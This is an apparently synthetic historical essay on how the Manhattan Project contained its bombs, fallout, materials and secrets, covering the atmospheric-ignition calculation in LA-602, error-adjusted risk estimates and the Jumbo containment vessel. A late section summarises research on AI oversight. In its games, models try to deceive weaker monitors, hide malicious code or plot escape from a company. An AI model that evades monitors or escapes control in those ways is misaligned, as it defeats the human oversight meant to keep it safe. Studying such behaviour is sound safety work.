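# How Weapons Programmes Contained Dangerous Technology, from Los Alamos to Advanced AI

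## What weapons programmes had to contain, and how to tell whether they succeeded

Containment, in a weapons programme, means keeping a dangerous technology, its effects or the knowledge of it within limits set in advance. A limit can be physical, like the boundary of a test range or the wall of a shielded cell, or it can be a rule about who may know what. Since the 1940s military programmes have tried to contain explosions, radioactive debris, fissile metals, pathogens, software and designs. (The Cold War policy of containment, under which the United States tried to stop Soviet influence from spreading, is a different subject that happens to share the name.)

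The central case is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, and in particular its design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. People concerned with advanced AI study it because, as *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) points out, its scientists knew beforehand that their work could change world affairs, and historians have since recorded in detail which of their plans succeeded. Ord offers the comparison only as a source of hints, and how far it holds is disputed.

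### How a fission bomb works

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces when neutrons struck them. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch calculated that each break released so much energy that it had to be a new kind of process, which Frisch named fission. A splitting uranium nucleus also releases neutrons, usually two, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Energy Department's short official history. If those neutrons split more nuclei, which release more neutrons, the result is a chain reaction.

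The course of a chain reaction depends on k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. At exactly 1 it runs steadily, as in a reactor. Above 1 it multiplies, and one fission becomes kⁿ after n generations. With k = 2, eighty generations give 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium-235. In a bomb this takes a fraction of a microsecond. Because of the doubling, most of the energy is released in the last few generations, and by then the metal is hot enough to blow itself apart. As it expands, more neutrons escape without hitting a nucleus, and the chain reaction stops. A fission explosion therefore limits itself, and much of bomb design is about delaying that end for a few more generations.

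A neutron that reaches the surface of the metal escapes without splitting anything. A small lump has a lot of surface for its volume, so it loses too many neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. The critical mass is the smallest amount that can sustain one in given conditions. A heavy jacket around the metal, called a tamper, lowers the critical mass by bouncing neutrons back in. Early estimates varied widely. A British committee settled on ten kilograms of uranium-235 in the summer of 1941, and that November an American one gave a range of two to 100. By 1943 the physicist Robert Serber had arrived at 15 kilograms for uranium-235 inside a uranium tamper and 5 for plutonium. Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961) judged both figures about right in *Manhattan District History*, the laboratory's own account, written just after the war. They attributed this partly to luck, because many of Serber's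 assumptions were rough guesses.

The critical mass made the bomb hard to test and hard to handle safely. No explosion is possible below it, so nobody could try the bomb out on a small scale. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's public account of August 1945, acknowledged this difficulty. A chemical explosive can sit in a shell for years, but as Hawkins and colleagues explain, a stray neutron from a cosmic ray will set off a lump of uranium or plutonium well above the critical mass within a fraction of a second. The designers therefore had to keep the metal in a harmless arrangement until the moment of firing and then change that arrangement very fast. If the chain reaction starts while the parts are still coming together, which the physicists called predetonation, the explosion is weak and most of the material is wasted.

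The simpler of the two designs fired one subcritical piece of metal down a gun barrel into another. It suited uranium-235, and the laboratory meant to use it for plutonium too. But the first reactor-made plutonium, which arrived in the summer of 1944, turned out to contain plutonium-240, an isotope that fissions spontaneously and gives off neutrons. No gun could bring the pieces together fast enough to keep those neutrons from starting the chain reaction too early. The project dropped the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944. The remaining option was implosion, which uses shaped explosives to compress plutonium until it becomes critical. Hawkins and colleagues describe it as "the only real hope, and from current evidence a not very good one". Los Alamos reorganised around the problem and tested the result at Trinity, the first nuclear test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

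### The Manhattan Project and where its money went

The Army's Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942 and a month later put the project under Leslie Groves, an engineer officer whose last large job had been building the Pentagon. In October, as Physics Today's *Revisiting the Los Alamos Primer* recounts, J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, proposed to Groves a central laboratory to coordinate the research. Groves agreed and chose him to direct it. Groves enforced compartmentalization, which meant telling people only what they needed to know for their own jobs, but Oppenheimer wanted an isolated site where the scientists could talk freely among themselves, and he largely got it. When the physicist Robert Serber lectured to about fifty of the new staff in 1943, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he began by telling them that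 the object was "a practical military weapon". Many workers at the project's other sites did not learn what they were making until the radio reported the bombing of Hiroshima.

Those other sites took most of the money, because they made the metal. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which has three more neutrons but is chemically identical, so no chemical process can separate them. Engineers had to exploit the tiny difference in weight repeatedly. In 1940 a single laboratory instrument would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235. Plutonium offered a way round this, because a reactor turns uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can then extract. But the uranium comes out of the reactor so radioactive that operators had to extract the plutonium by remote control from behind thick concrete.

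Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion in the dollars of the day:

| Site | Task | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Separating uranium-235; pilot plutonium plant | $1,188 million | 62.9% |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | $390 million | 20.6% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and building the bombs | $74 million | 3.9% |
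| Everything else | Raw materials, other research, heavy water, overheads | $237 million | 12.5% |

Nearly three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's spending went on plant and the rest on operations. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) concludes from these figures that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research, and that this explains Germany's failure better than any gap in its physicists' understanding, because Germany never came near building the factories. This matters for containment because a rival who learned how the bomb worked still had to build the factories, which were most of the expense.

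Distance was the first safeguard at the factories. At Oak Ridge, the Army put the plants in separate valleys away from the town, for security and to contain any explosion. The planners moved full-scale plutonium production to Hanford partly because Knoxville was uncomfortably close to Oak Ridge. On Hanford's nearly half a million acres, they set the three reactors about six miles apart and the chemical separation plants almost ten miles to the south.

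The first reactor broke the rule. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, allowed Enrico Fermi's team to build it in a racket court under the stands of the university stadium, without telling Groves or the scientific committee above him. When they found out in November 1942, Groves and a group of scientists took several days to satisfy themselves that the reaction would not run out of control in the middle of a city. Gosling reports that Fermi's calculations already gave reasonable assurance of this. The reactor started up on 2 December at a power of half a watt.

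The workforce peaked at about 125,000 in June 1944, nearly one American in every thousand. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used the project's own personnel report to estimate that about half a million people had worked on it by August 1945. The total was so much higher than the peak because construction crews turned over at 20 percent a month at Hanford and 17 percent at Oak Ridge. The total matters more for secrecy, because everyone who quit left with knowledge of what they had seen. Los Alamos employed a couple of thousand people at most. One popular measure of the project's size is probably wrong. Gosling says Oak Ridge used a seventh of all the power produced in the country, but Wellerstein, using electricity records that Cameron Reed found, puts the figure nearer 0.9 percent.

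### Three questions at Los Alamos

Asking whether Los Alamos could contain what it was making runs together three questions, and each has its own answer.

The project's theorists had to establish that the explosion would stay bounded. The fission reaction limits itself, as described above, but the heat of a bomb might in principle have set off a different reaction in the nitrogen of the air. The theorists ruled this out by calculation. They also had to predict how much damage a working bomb would do. Serber's report gave a radius of destruction of about two miles for a bomb equal to 100,000 tons of explosive, and early estimates put the lethal range of radiation at 1,000 yards. Because they could not run a small trial, they had only theory and laboratory measurements to go on until the morning of the test.

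Theory helped much less in predicting whether the debris and the plutonium would stay contained. Hawkins and colleagues call radioactive poisoning of the atmosphere a "more immediate and less spectacular" danger than igniting it, and they record that nobody knew at the outset what share of a bomb's radioactivity would remain at the site of the explosion. The rest would travel with the cloud and come down elsewhere as fallout. Plutonium was a hazard long before any explosion, since one gram gives off two billion alpha particles a second and people had to purify, cast and machine it. Weather, equipment and working habits all affect whether such material stays contained, so the question came up again with every test and every shift.

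The Manhattan Project had to keep knowledge secret as well as materials secure. Stolen knowledge is harder to detect than stolen metal, which leaves a gap in the inventory, because someone can memorise a design and leave every document in its safe. Soviet agents on the staff passed on what they knew in this way. The project could not have kept some of the knowledge secret, because physicists in several countries had independently worked out chain reactions by 1939. In 1946, Congress created a legal category, Restricted Data, for information about nuclear weapons and the materials for them.

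Containing one danger did not mean the others were contained. The Trinity explosion stayed bounded, but Groves could not infer from that whether spies had been kept out, and it did not protect the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat who fell ill from the fallout of a far larger American test in 1954. Precautions could also work against each other, as when secrecy limited safety warnings. A worker at one of the Oak Ridge uranium plants remembered a military policeman telling her that she and her co-workers should flee at once if she ever noticed an odour she had never smelled before, but he could not tell her more.

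### Four tests of success

We can judge programmes as different as plutonium production and cyberweapon development by the same four tests: whether anything escaped, how much delay containment achieved, what accidents followed, and what the programme gave up for containment.

Escape is harder to judge than it sounds, because an escape enters the record only if somebody notices it, and a clean record may just mean that nobody tried very hard. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) argues that the bomb's secrecy kept out Congress and the American public while Soviet intelligence got deep inside, and that Germany and Japan stayed ignorant largely because they had little capacity to gather intelligence in the United States. On that reading, the Axis powers' ignorance is poor evidence that the secrecy worked.

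Estimating delay starts with lead time, the interval between the first group's success and a rival's. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after Trinity. Secrecy does not account for that whole gap, because the Soviet programme also had to find uranium and build its own plants, with a workforce that some estimates put at 600,000. The delay due to containment is how much sooner the rival would have succeeded had the first group contained nothing, which has to be estimated because it cannot be observed directly. The spending figures do suggest where containment could cause delay. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021), a review of Wellerstein's book on the subject, notes that Oppenheimer argued after the war for a system of control that concentrated more on nuclear materials than on documents.

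The accident test covers people inside the site as well as outside it. Louis Slotin, a Los Alamos physicist, died within a year of Trinity after a plutonium core began an unintended chain reaction. A count of leaks and thefts would not include his death.

Containment takes money and time, and it also reduces outside scrutiny. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who oversaw wartime research for President Roosevelt, guessed in December 1942 that the bomb would cost $400 million. It cost about $2 billion, and Wellerstein argues that secrecy hid both the overrun and a shift in purpose from deterring a German bomb to using an American one on Japan. Gosling considers the same secrecy a blessing in disguise, since it let Groves make decisions with little regard for peacetime politics. Both descriptions fit the facts. The extra $1.6 billion shouldn't be blamed on containment, since it came mainly from the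 difficulty of the work and the hurry to finish it. But secrecy kept anyone outside a very small circle from asking whether the project was still worth the money or still had its original purpose.

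## Ruling out an explosion without limit: the atmospheric ignition question

A fission explosion ends when the bomb's metal flies apart, but in July 1942 Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist, thought of a reaction that might continue. He was at Berkeley with a small group of theorists whom Oppenheimer had gathered to study the bomb. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the others included Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber. The group had begun to consider a far more powerful weapon, in which the heat of a fission bomb would make nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse and release energy. Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Nitrogen nuclei also release energy when they fuse. If the first few to fuse heated nearby nuclei enough to make them fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole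 atmosphere.

Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel by train to Michigan, where his superior, Arthur Compton, was on holiday by a lake. Compton was a good person to ask because, as Wiescher and Langanke explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), he was the leading expert on how light scatters off electrons, which affects how fast a very hot gas cools. Compton recalled in his memoirs that he and Oppenheimer decided they needed further experiments to be sure. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the visit to July 1943, but Bethe's recollection and the date of the Berkeley meeting both point to 1942.

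Bethe, who had worked out the main fusion reactions in the sun, did not believe "from the first minute" that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast or, much more rarely, tunnel through the barrier created by the repulsion. Two nitrogen nuclei, with seven units of charge each, repel each other 49 times as strongly as two deuterium nuclei, with one unit each, at the same distance. Bethe calculated how often nitrogen nuclei would get through and found it "just incredibly unlikely", as he later told the journalist John Horgan in an interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller was quickly convinced, and so was Oppenheimer when he got back from Michigan.

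### The energy balance in LA-602

The fullest surviving account of the physics is report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, so it can't be the calculation the test relied on. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, which was never published. The wartime reasoning was probably similar, and Bethe insisted that the answer was "absolutely clear" before the test.

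Konopinski, Marvin and Teller asked whether a patch of very hot air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy by radiation. If the losses are always larger, the patch cools and the reaction dies out, whatever started it. They had to guess several of the quantities they needed, and each time they chose the value that made ignition more likely.

The most important unknown was how readily two nitrogen nuclei react. Physicists express this as a cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, and measure it in barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Nobody had measured the cross section for two nitrogen nuclei, so the three physicists assumed that every pair that touched would fuse, which gave 2 barns from the geometrical size of the nuclei. In one version of the calculation they used 2 barns at all energies, ignoring the electrical repulsion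 between the nuclei. In another they let the figure fall at lower energies, using George Gamow's formula for the chance of tunnelling through the barrier that this repulsion creates.

They also assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield when two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and an alpha particle, and that all of this energy stayed where it was released. The rate of gain is then

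gain per nitrogen nucleus = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, and ⟨σv⟩ is the cross section times the relative speed of the nuclei, averaged over all the speeds found at a given temperature. The half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei. With the cross section fixed at 2 barns, the gain comes to 0.42√T MeV per microsecond. The temperature T is also in MeV, as is usual for very hot matter, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees Celsius.

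The losses come from electrons. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them, a process called bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"). Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. A region large enough to trap the X-rays would not burn either, because filling it with radiation at the necessary temperature would take many orders of magnitude more energy than fusion could supply.

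The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor, and found it "disquieting" that this ratio shrank as the air got hotter. The electrons lag further behind the nuclei as the temperature rises, so the losses grow more slowly than the gains. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes their figure of about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. At 10 MeV each nucleus gains about 1.3 MeV per microsecond, so a ratio of 1.6 means it loses only about 2.1 MeV per microsecond.

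This safety factor is small for a question about the survival of life on earth, but it is based on a high cross section and a temperature far out of reach. The margin would have vanished if the true cross section had been 3.2 barns. The calculation used 2 barns, which was already a generous guess, since physicists had measured the cross section for neutrons striking nitrogen at only about an eighth of a barn, even at its peaks. The calculation also used a temperature of 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees, whereas Wiescher and Langanke put the air in a nuclear fireball at a few million degrees. At realistic temperatures, the repulsion between the nuclei makes fusion very rare, and the safety factor is much larger.

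LA-602 also covers the other ways air might burn. An explosion over the sea would throw up steam, which contains hydrogen, and hydrogen can also react with nitrogen. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that this reaction could not add significantly to the energy they had already allowed for, and neither could secondary reactions set off by fragments from the initial reactions.

### How much air a bomb would have to heat

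Heating a small pocket of air to 10 MeV would not ignite the atmosphere, because the fast particles would escape and take their energy with them. The three physicists therefore considered a sphere of air 57 metres in radius, containing about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei and 3 × 10³² electrons. To heat it to 10 MeV, a fission bomb would have to split about 1.5 million kilograms of uranium or plutonium and put all the energy into the air. The Trinity bomb, at 20 kilotons, split about one kilogram. The energy required is roughly 29,000 megatons, nearly 600 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested at 50 megatons in 1961. An actual bomb would have to be larger still, because a fission bomb releases most of its energy as radiation, which does little to heat the nuclei.

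A deuterium bomb worried the three physicists more. Deuterium nuclei have so little charge that the electrons around them radiate inefficiently, which leaves more of the bomb's energy in fast particles that could heat the air. But the heated air would still lose energy through Compton scattering, in which X-rays collide with electrons. X-rays crossing a large enough sphere of hot air will usually hit electrons before they escape. These collisions ordinarily transfer energy to the electrons, but electrons this hot mostly transfer energy to the X-rays instead, so even more of the heat turns into radiation and becomes useless for fusion. This extra loss would set in after a burning front had travelled on the order of 100 metres, a very short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

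Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less confident on the last page than in the abstract. They admitted the "distant" possibility that air could burn in "some other less simple mode" than the one they had modelled. They added that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was so complex and had so little experimental support.

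The radiation estimates were tested experimentally well before the fusion estimates. Wiescher describes secret wartime experiments with an accelerator at the University of Notre Dame, in Indiana, which confirmed Compton's estimates of the energy that radiation would carry off. There was no comparable test of fusion until 1952, when a cyclotron built for the purpose started up at Oak Ridge. Alexander Zucker and others used it to fire nitrogen at nitrogen and found that fusion was less likely than the 2-barn assumption implied. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the government wanted the numbers. The check came seven years after Trinity, in the same year as the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test.

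### Where "three in a million" comes from

The best-known number in this story, a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. As Nautilus retells her account, Compton decided that the project should go ahead only if calculations put the chance below three in a million. The number was therefore the limit of the risk he would accept, and the calculated risk was supposedly lower. LA-602 contains a ratio of energy rates but no probability.

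The number has changed in retelling. In Horgan's account, Compton approved the test at odds of slightly less than one in three million, and the news report *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* repeats this. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story apocryphal and gives the figure as 3 × 10⁻⁵, or thirty in a million, which is about 90 times as high.

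Bethe rejected all such figures. When the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived Buck's story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". The interview itself is also open to doubt, because many of Compton's lines in it match his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Still, Bethe's recollections suggest how Compton might have come to think in odds. He told Horgan that Compton never saw his calculations, or Konopinski's better ones, and that the idea went on "spooking in his mind". The three-in-a-million figure is poor evidence of what anyone calculated, though it may be fair evidence that a senior project official still thought years later that the danger was small rather than nil.

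### A check made in secret

Ord credits the physicists with investigating Teller's idea, which other teams might have laughed off, but he is less happy with the conditions in which they did so. Secrecy ruled out any outside review, so a question about the survival of humanity got less scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper. The people checking also wanted the bomb for their country, which gave them a reason to prefer a reassuring answer. Ord suggests two precautions that would have been possible even in secret: a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead, and a separate group of physicists to work through the problem from scratch. Compton never saw Bethe's calculation, which suggests that checking was loose even among people who were cleared to see everything.

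Nobody has found evidence that the scientists raised the question with any civilian authority. James Conant, the chemist who helped direct wartime research, had at least heard of it. The flash at Trinity lasted so much longer than he expected that he first thought the atmosphere had caught fire, a possibility people had joked about minutes earlier and on which Enrico Fermi had been offering bets. In Germany, a similar worry did reach Hitler. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission chain reaction could be kept under control with certainty, and getting no final answer. Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the possibility that the earth he ruled might become a glowing star. This was not why Germany failed to build a bomb, but Hitler seems to have heard more about the danger than Roosevelt is known to have.

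In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air. He added that the risk had been greater at Trinity, when the physicists were extrapolating further from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb and had a motive to make it look safe by comparison, but it is still striking that he described Trinity in those terms only three months after the test.

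In March 1946, the Navy was preparing to explode a bomb underwater at Bikini Atoll. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in high-pressure physics who was not part of the project, wrote to Bethe to ask whether the explosion might set off fusion in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he objected to the form of the argument. To an outsider, he wrote, the case for "running even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe appears exceedingly weak". He feared most that the public would find out how flimsy the evidence had been and turn against science in general. Los Alamos forwarded the letter to Groves, but it had no known effect on the test. The letter may have prompted LA-602, which followed five months later. The admiral in charge, William Blandy, told the public that he was not "an atomic playboy" and that the bomb would not start a chain reaction in the water.

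Dudley's article had called for someone to redo the calculation on a modern computer. In 1979, 34 years after the first nuclear test, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California published the result that settled the physics. They worked out what an atmosphere or ocean would have to be like for a nuclear detonation to spread through it indefinitely. Neither the earth's air nor its oceans met those conditions "under any circumstances". An ocean with twenty times as much deuterium as the real one could burn, but only if a bomb of 20 million megatons set it off, 400,000 times the yield of the 1961 Soviet test. Wood was a protégé of Teller's, so this was not a fully independent check, but the paper appeared in *Physical Review A*, where any physicist could look for mistakes.

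### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Bethe turned out to be right, which leaves open how much weight anyone should have put on his answer in 1945. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine this problem in general. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability we actually want is

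P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The second term covers the case in which the experts have made a mistake. It hardly matters for everyday risks, but it can easily be the larger term when the calculated risk is tiny. Even a claim of impossibility, such as Bethe's "simply impossible", only sets P(X | A) to zero and leaves the second term unchanged.

Suppose that the calculated risk of ignition really had been three in a million. Suppose also that there was a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and that in that case the risk was one in 1,000. The first term is then 2.97 in a million and the second is 10 in a million, for a total of about 13 in a million, more than four times Compton's supposed limit. The result depends heavily on two numbers that nobody knew:

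| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed: 1 in 10,000 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 1,000 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.1 in a million | 4 in a million | 13 in a million |
| 1% | 4 in a million | 13 in a million | 103 in a million |
| 10% | 13 in a million | 103 in a million | 1,003 in a million |

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on how often careful people make mistakes. One study of biomedical papers, adjusting for how little scrutiny most journals receive, estimated that between 0.1 and 1 percent deserve retraction. Hospital staff, who also have strong reasons to be accurate, make dosing errors in about 1 to 2 percent of cases. Physicists are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but it would be surprising if they were thousands of times better. Even if the arithmetic is right, the theory can be wrong or the model can leave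 out something important. Los Alamos made the second kind of error before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, whose yield was about three times the prediction.

A later, fully documented case concerned a particle collider that Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York switched on in 2000. Before it started, physicists estimated the chance that it would produce a form of matter able to consume the earth at less than two in a billion per year. They noted that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without harm. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this reasoning. If such disasters were common, only people on planets that had escaped them would be alive to cite the record. Their corrected argument gave an even lower risk, but by then the collider had been running for five years on a flawed safety case. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near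 Geneva, one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but no human argument is reliable enough to support so small a number.

Allowing for a flawed argument will almost always raise a probability that starts near zero, because it has little room to fall. The objection that the flaw might just as well have overstated the danger works for moderate risks. Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that when there is no apparent mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. Atmospheric ignition did have a mechanism, so it needed a calculation.

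The practical remedy is to have several arguments that would not all fail together. LA-602 does this better than its reputation suggests. It uses a fixed 2-barn cross section, so its energy balance does not depend on calculating the electrical repulsion correctly. The volume of air that a bomb would have to heat is a separate obstacle to ignition, and so is Compton scattering. The Manhattan Project's official history added that matter throughout the observable universe seems to be stable. An error in any one of these arguments would not have invalidated the others. The weak point, which LA-602 acknowledges, was that the air might burn in some way the analysis had left out. An independent team would have been most useful in looking for such a way.

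Secrecy might have let the authors write more frankly about what they didn't know. Some readers have contrasted LA-602 with Brookhaven's public review of its collider, which struck them as public relations. In the online discussion *History is always for someone and for some purpose*, one commenter doubted that secrecy explains the difference, and pointed out that scientists on a secret project would know their funding depended on finding the risk acceptable.

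### A Compton constant for AI

Engels and colleagues, an MIT team that includes Tegmark, have proposed calculating the risk from artificial intelligence, as Compton supposedly did for the bomb. They define the Compton constant as the probability that an AI system far more capable than people escapes human control, which Tegmark estimates at 90 percent. Regulators already set numerical limits for other dangerous technologies, such as a US goal of less than one core-damaging accident per reactor every 10,000 years. PC Gamer quoted Tegmark as saying that it's "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", and he wants AI companies to calculate their own figures, preferably by a method that several of them have agreed on.

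The paper describes a first step towards a method. The team had AI models play games in which one model tries to get away with something and a weaker model tries to stop it: a hidden killer among villagers, a debater facing a judge, a programmer hiding malicious code, and an AI plotting its escape from a company. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the weaker side's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the difference in skill. Then they calculated how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model checked a slightly stronger one, which then checked the next, and so on. For a target 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the calculated success rate was 51.7 percent in the debate game, where a judge guessing at random would get 50, and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent in the other three games.

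They also point out that a single probability is not enough if the gamble is repeated. If each new generation of AI carries a 10 percent chance of permanent loss of control, the chance of remaining in control falls below half after seven generations. The Los Alamos physicists faced a similar problem, because each larger bomb or new setting, such as deep water, reopened a question they had answered for Trinity.

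These percentages do not estimate what would happen with a real system, and Engels and colleagues do not claim that they do. They told the models to be deceptive, kept the tasks simple, and used models that newer ones have long since surpassed. The procedure they analysed is still largely hypothetical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

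A more basic objection is that AI has no comparable physics. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not know the nitrogen cross section, but they knew it could hardly be much larger than the nucleus, and they knew how hot electrons radiate. They could therefore set an upper limit on the danger. Nobody has a similar limit for what a very capable AI might do. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects that the hazard is not even defined. A risk calculation multiplies the probability of a hazard by what is exposed to it and how vulnerable that is, and "AI" is too vague to serve as the hazard.

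*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) may contain the closest counterpart to LA-602's energy balance. It presents a model in which AI capability and human oversight grow at separate rates, to determine which pulls ahead. The results depend entirely on exponents that nobody has measured. The paper also states that using the ratio of oversight to capability to gauge safety is an assumption, whereas the equivalent ratio in 1946 followed from the conservation of energy.

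Without such a theory, people rely on judgement. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, personally puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Engels and colleagues cite others who think the chance of losing control is negligible, and some who think it is the default outcome. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute in September 2026 to work on the theory. Gowers (2026) says in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he joined its advisory panel because he does not know how worried he ought to be. He adds that Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would do far more for safety, at least in the short term.

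*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) partly answers the objection. It argues that AI differs from better-understood hazards in degree, because risk managers routinely work with imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from expert opinion. When a decision can't be put off, there is "no alternative to working with these rough materials". That is a reasonable defence of making estimates, but it doesn't make them comparable to LA-602. The flawed-argument problem matters most when a calculation gives a figure like three in a million, because even a small chance of error can outweigh the result. If the estimate is 10 percent, a 1 percent chance of a mistake barely changes it, and the estimate is already more than 30,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton.

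## Keeping blast and fallout within bounds during tests

Los Alamos had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but a successful test would still spread radioactive debris over New Mexico. In early 1944, the project's leaders worried more that the first plutonium bomb would fail. The implosion design surrounded the plutonium with more than two tons of chemical explosive, which would scatter the metal across the desert if it fired and no chain reaction followed. The Trinity bomb was to contain about six kilograms of plutonium, half the world's supply according to the National Park Service's *The Concrete Bowl*.

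Groves at first refused to allow a test. According to *A Few Words About This Picture* in Invention & Technology, he imagined telling Congress that he had used up the Hanford plant's entire output with nothing to show for it. He relented in March 1944, when Oppenheimer promised a reliable way to recover the plutonium from a failed test.

### Jumbo, a vessel for a failed bomb

Engineers considered sand, water and steel. *Trinity*, the test director's report (Bainbridge, 1976), describes a plan to bury the bomb in a cone-shaped pit filled and heaped with sand. This needed 15,000 pounds of sand per pound of explosive, or about 37,000 tons. The water method needed only 50 to 100 pounds of water per pound of explosive, held in a tank with the bomb hanging in an air space inside. To test this, researchers at Los Alamos built a concrete bowl 200 feet across, with a tank on a tower in the middle,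 to catch the water falling from a mock explosion and filter out the metal. They concluded that the method would not work at full scale.

That left steel. Jumbo was a cylinder with rounded ends, 10 feet across and 25 feet long on the inside, and it weighed 214 tons. Its makers, the boiler firm Babcock & Wilcox, wrapped sheet steel around a six-inch shell until the central wall was 16 inches thick. (Gibson (2023), in *Containing solutions*, gives 14 inches, but 16 fits the outside diameter of 12 feet 8 inches.)

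The vessel had to withstand about 4,900 pounds of explosive going off five feet from its wall. Nobody had useful data on such violent blasts at such short range, so Carlson, in *Confinement of an Explosion by a Steel Vessel*, worked backwards from how far small steel vessels stretched when he set off charges inside them. His results fitted the formula

peak pressure = 2,200 × W / R³

where the pressure is in pounds per square inch, W is the weight of explosive in pounds and R is the distance to the wall in feet. For Jumbo this gives about 86,000 pounds per square inch, nearly 6,000 times the pressure of the atmosphere.

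No practicable wall could resist the peak pressure by strength alone, so Carlson, a civil engineer from Berkeley, relied on the wall's weight and its capacity to stretch. The peak lasts less than a millisecond, only long enough to start a heavy wall moving outwards. The steel then absorbs the energy of that motion by stretching. Afterwards the wall has to hold only the steady pressure of the hot gas, which Carlson put at about a tenth of the peak. His first models, spheres at one-tenth scale, should have held 4.5 pounds of explosive but failed at about 2 pounds. Cylindrical models held 3.5 pounds and stretched by 2 to 4 percent, even though their walls were thinner in proportion than Jumbo's.

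Bainbridge noted that after a failed test inside Jumbo, plutonium dispersed in the condensed steam might have become critical, with the steel walls around it reflecting neutrons. The chemists would have had to add boron, which absorbs neutrons, to prevent a chain reaction.

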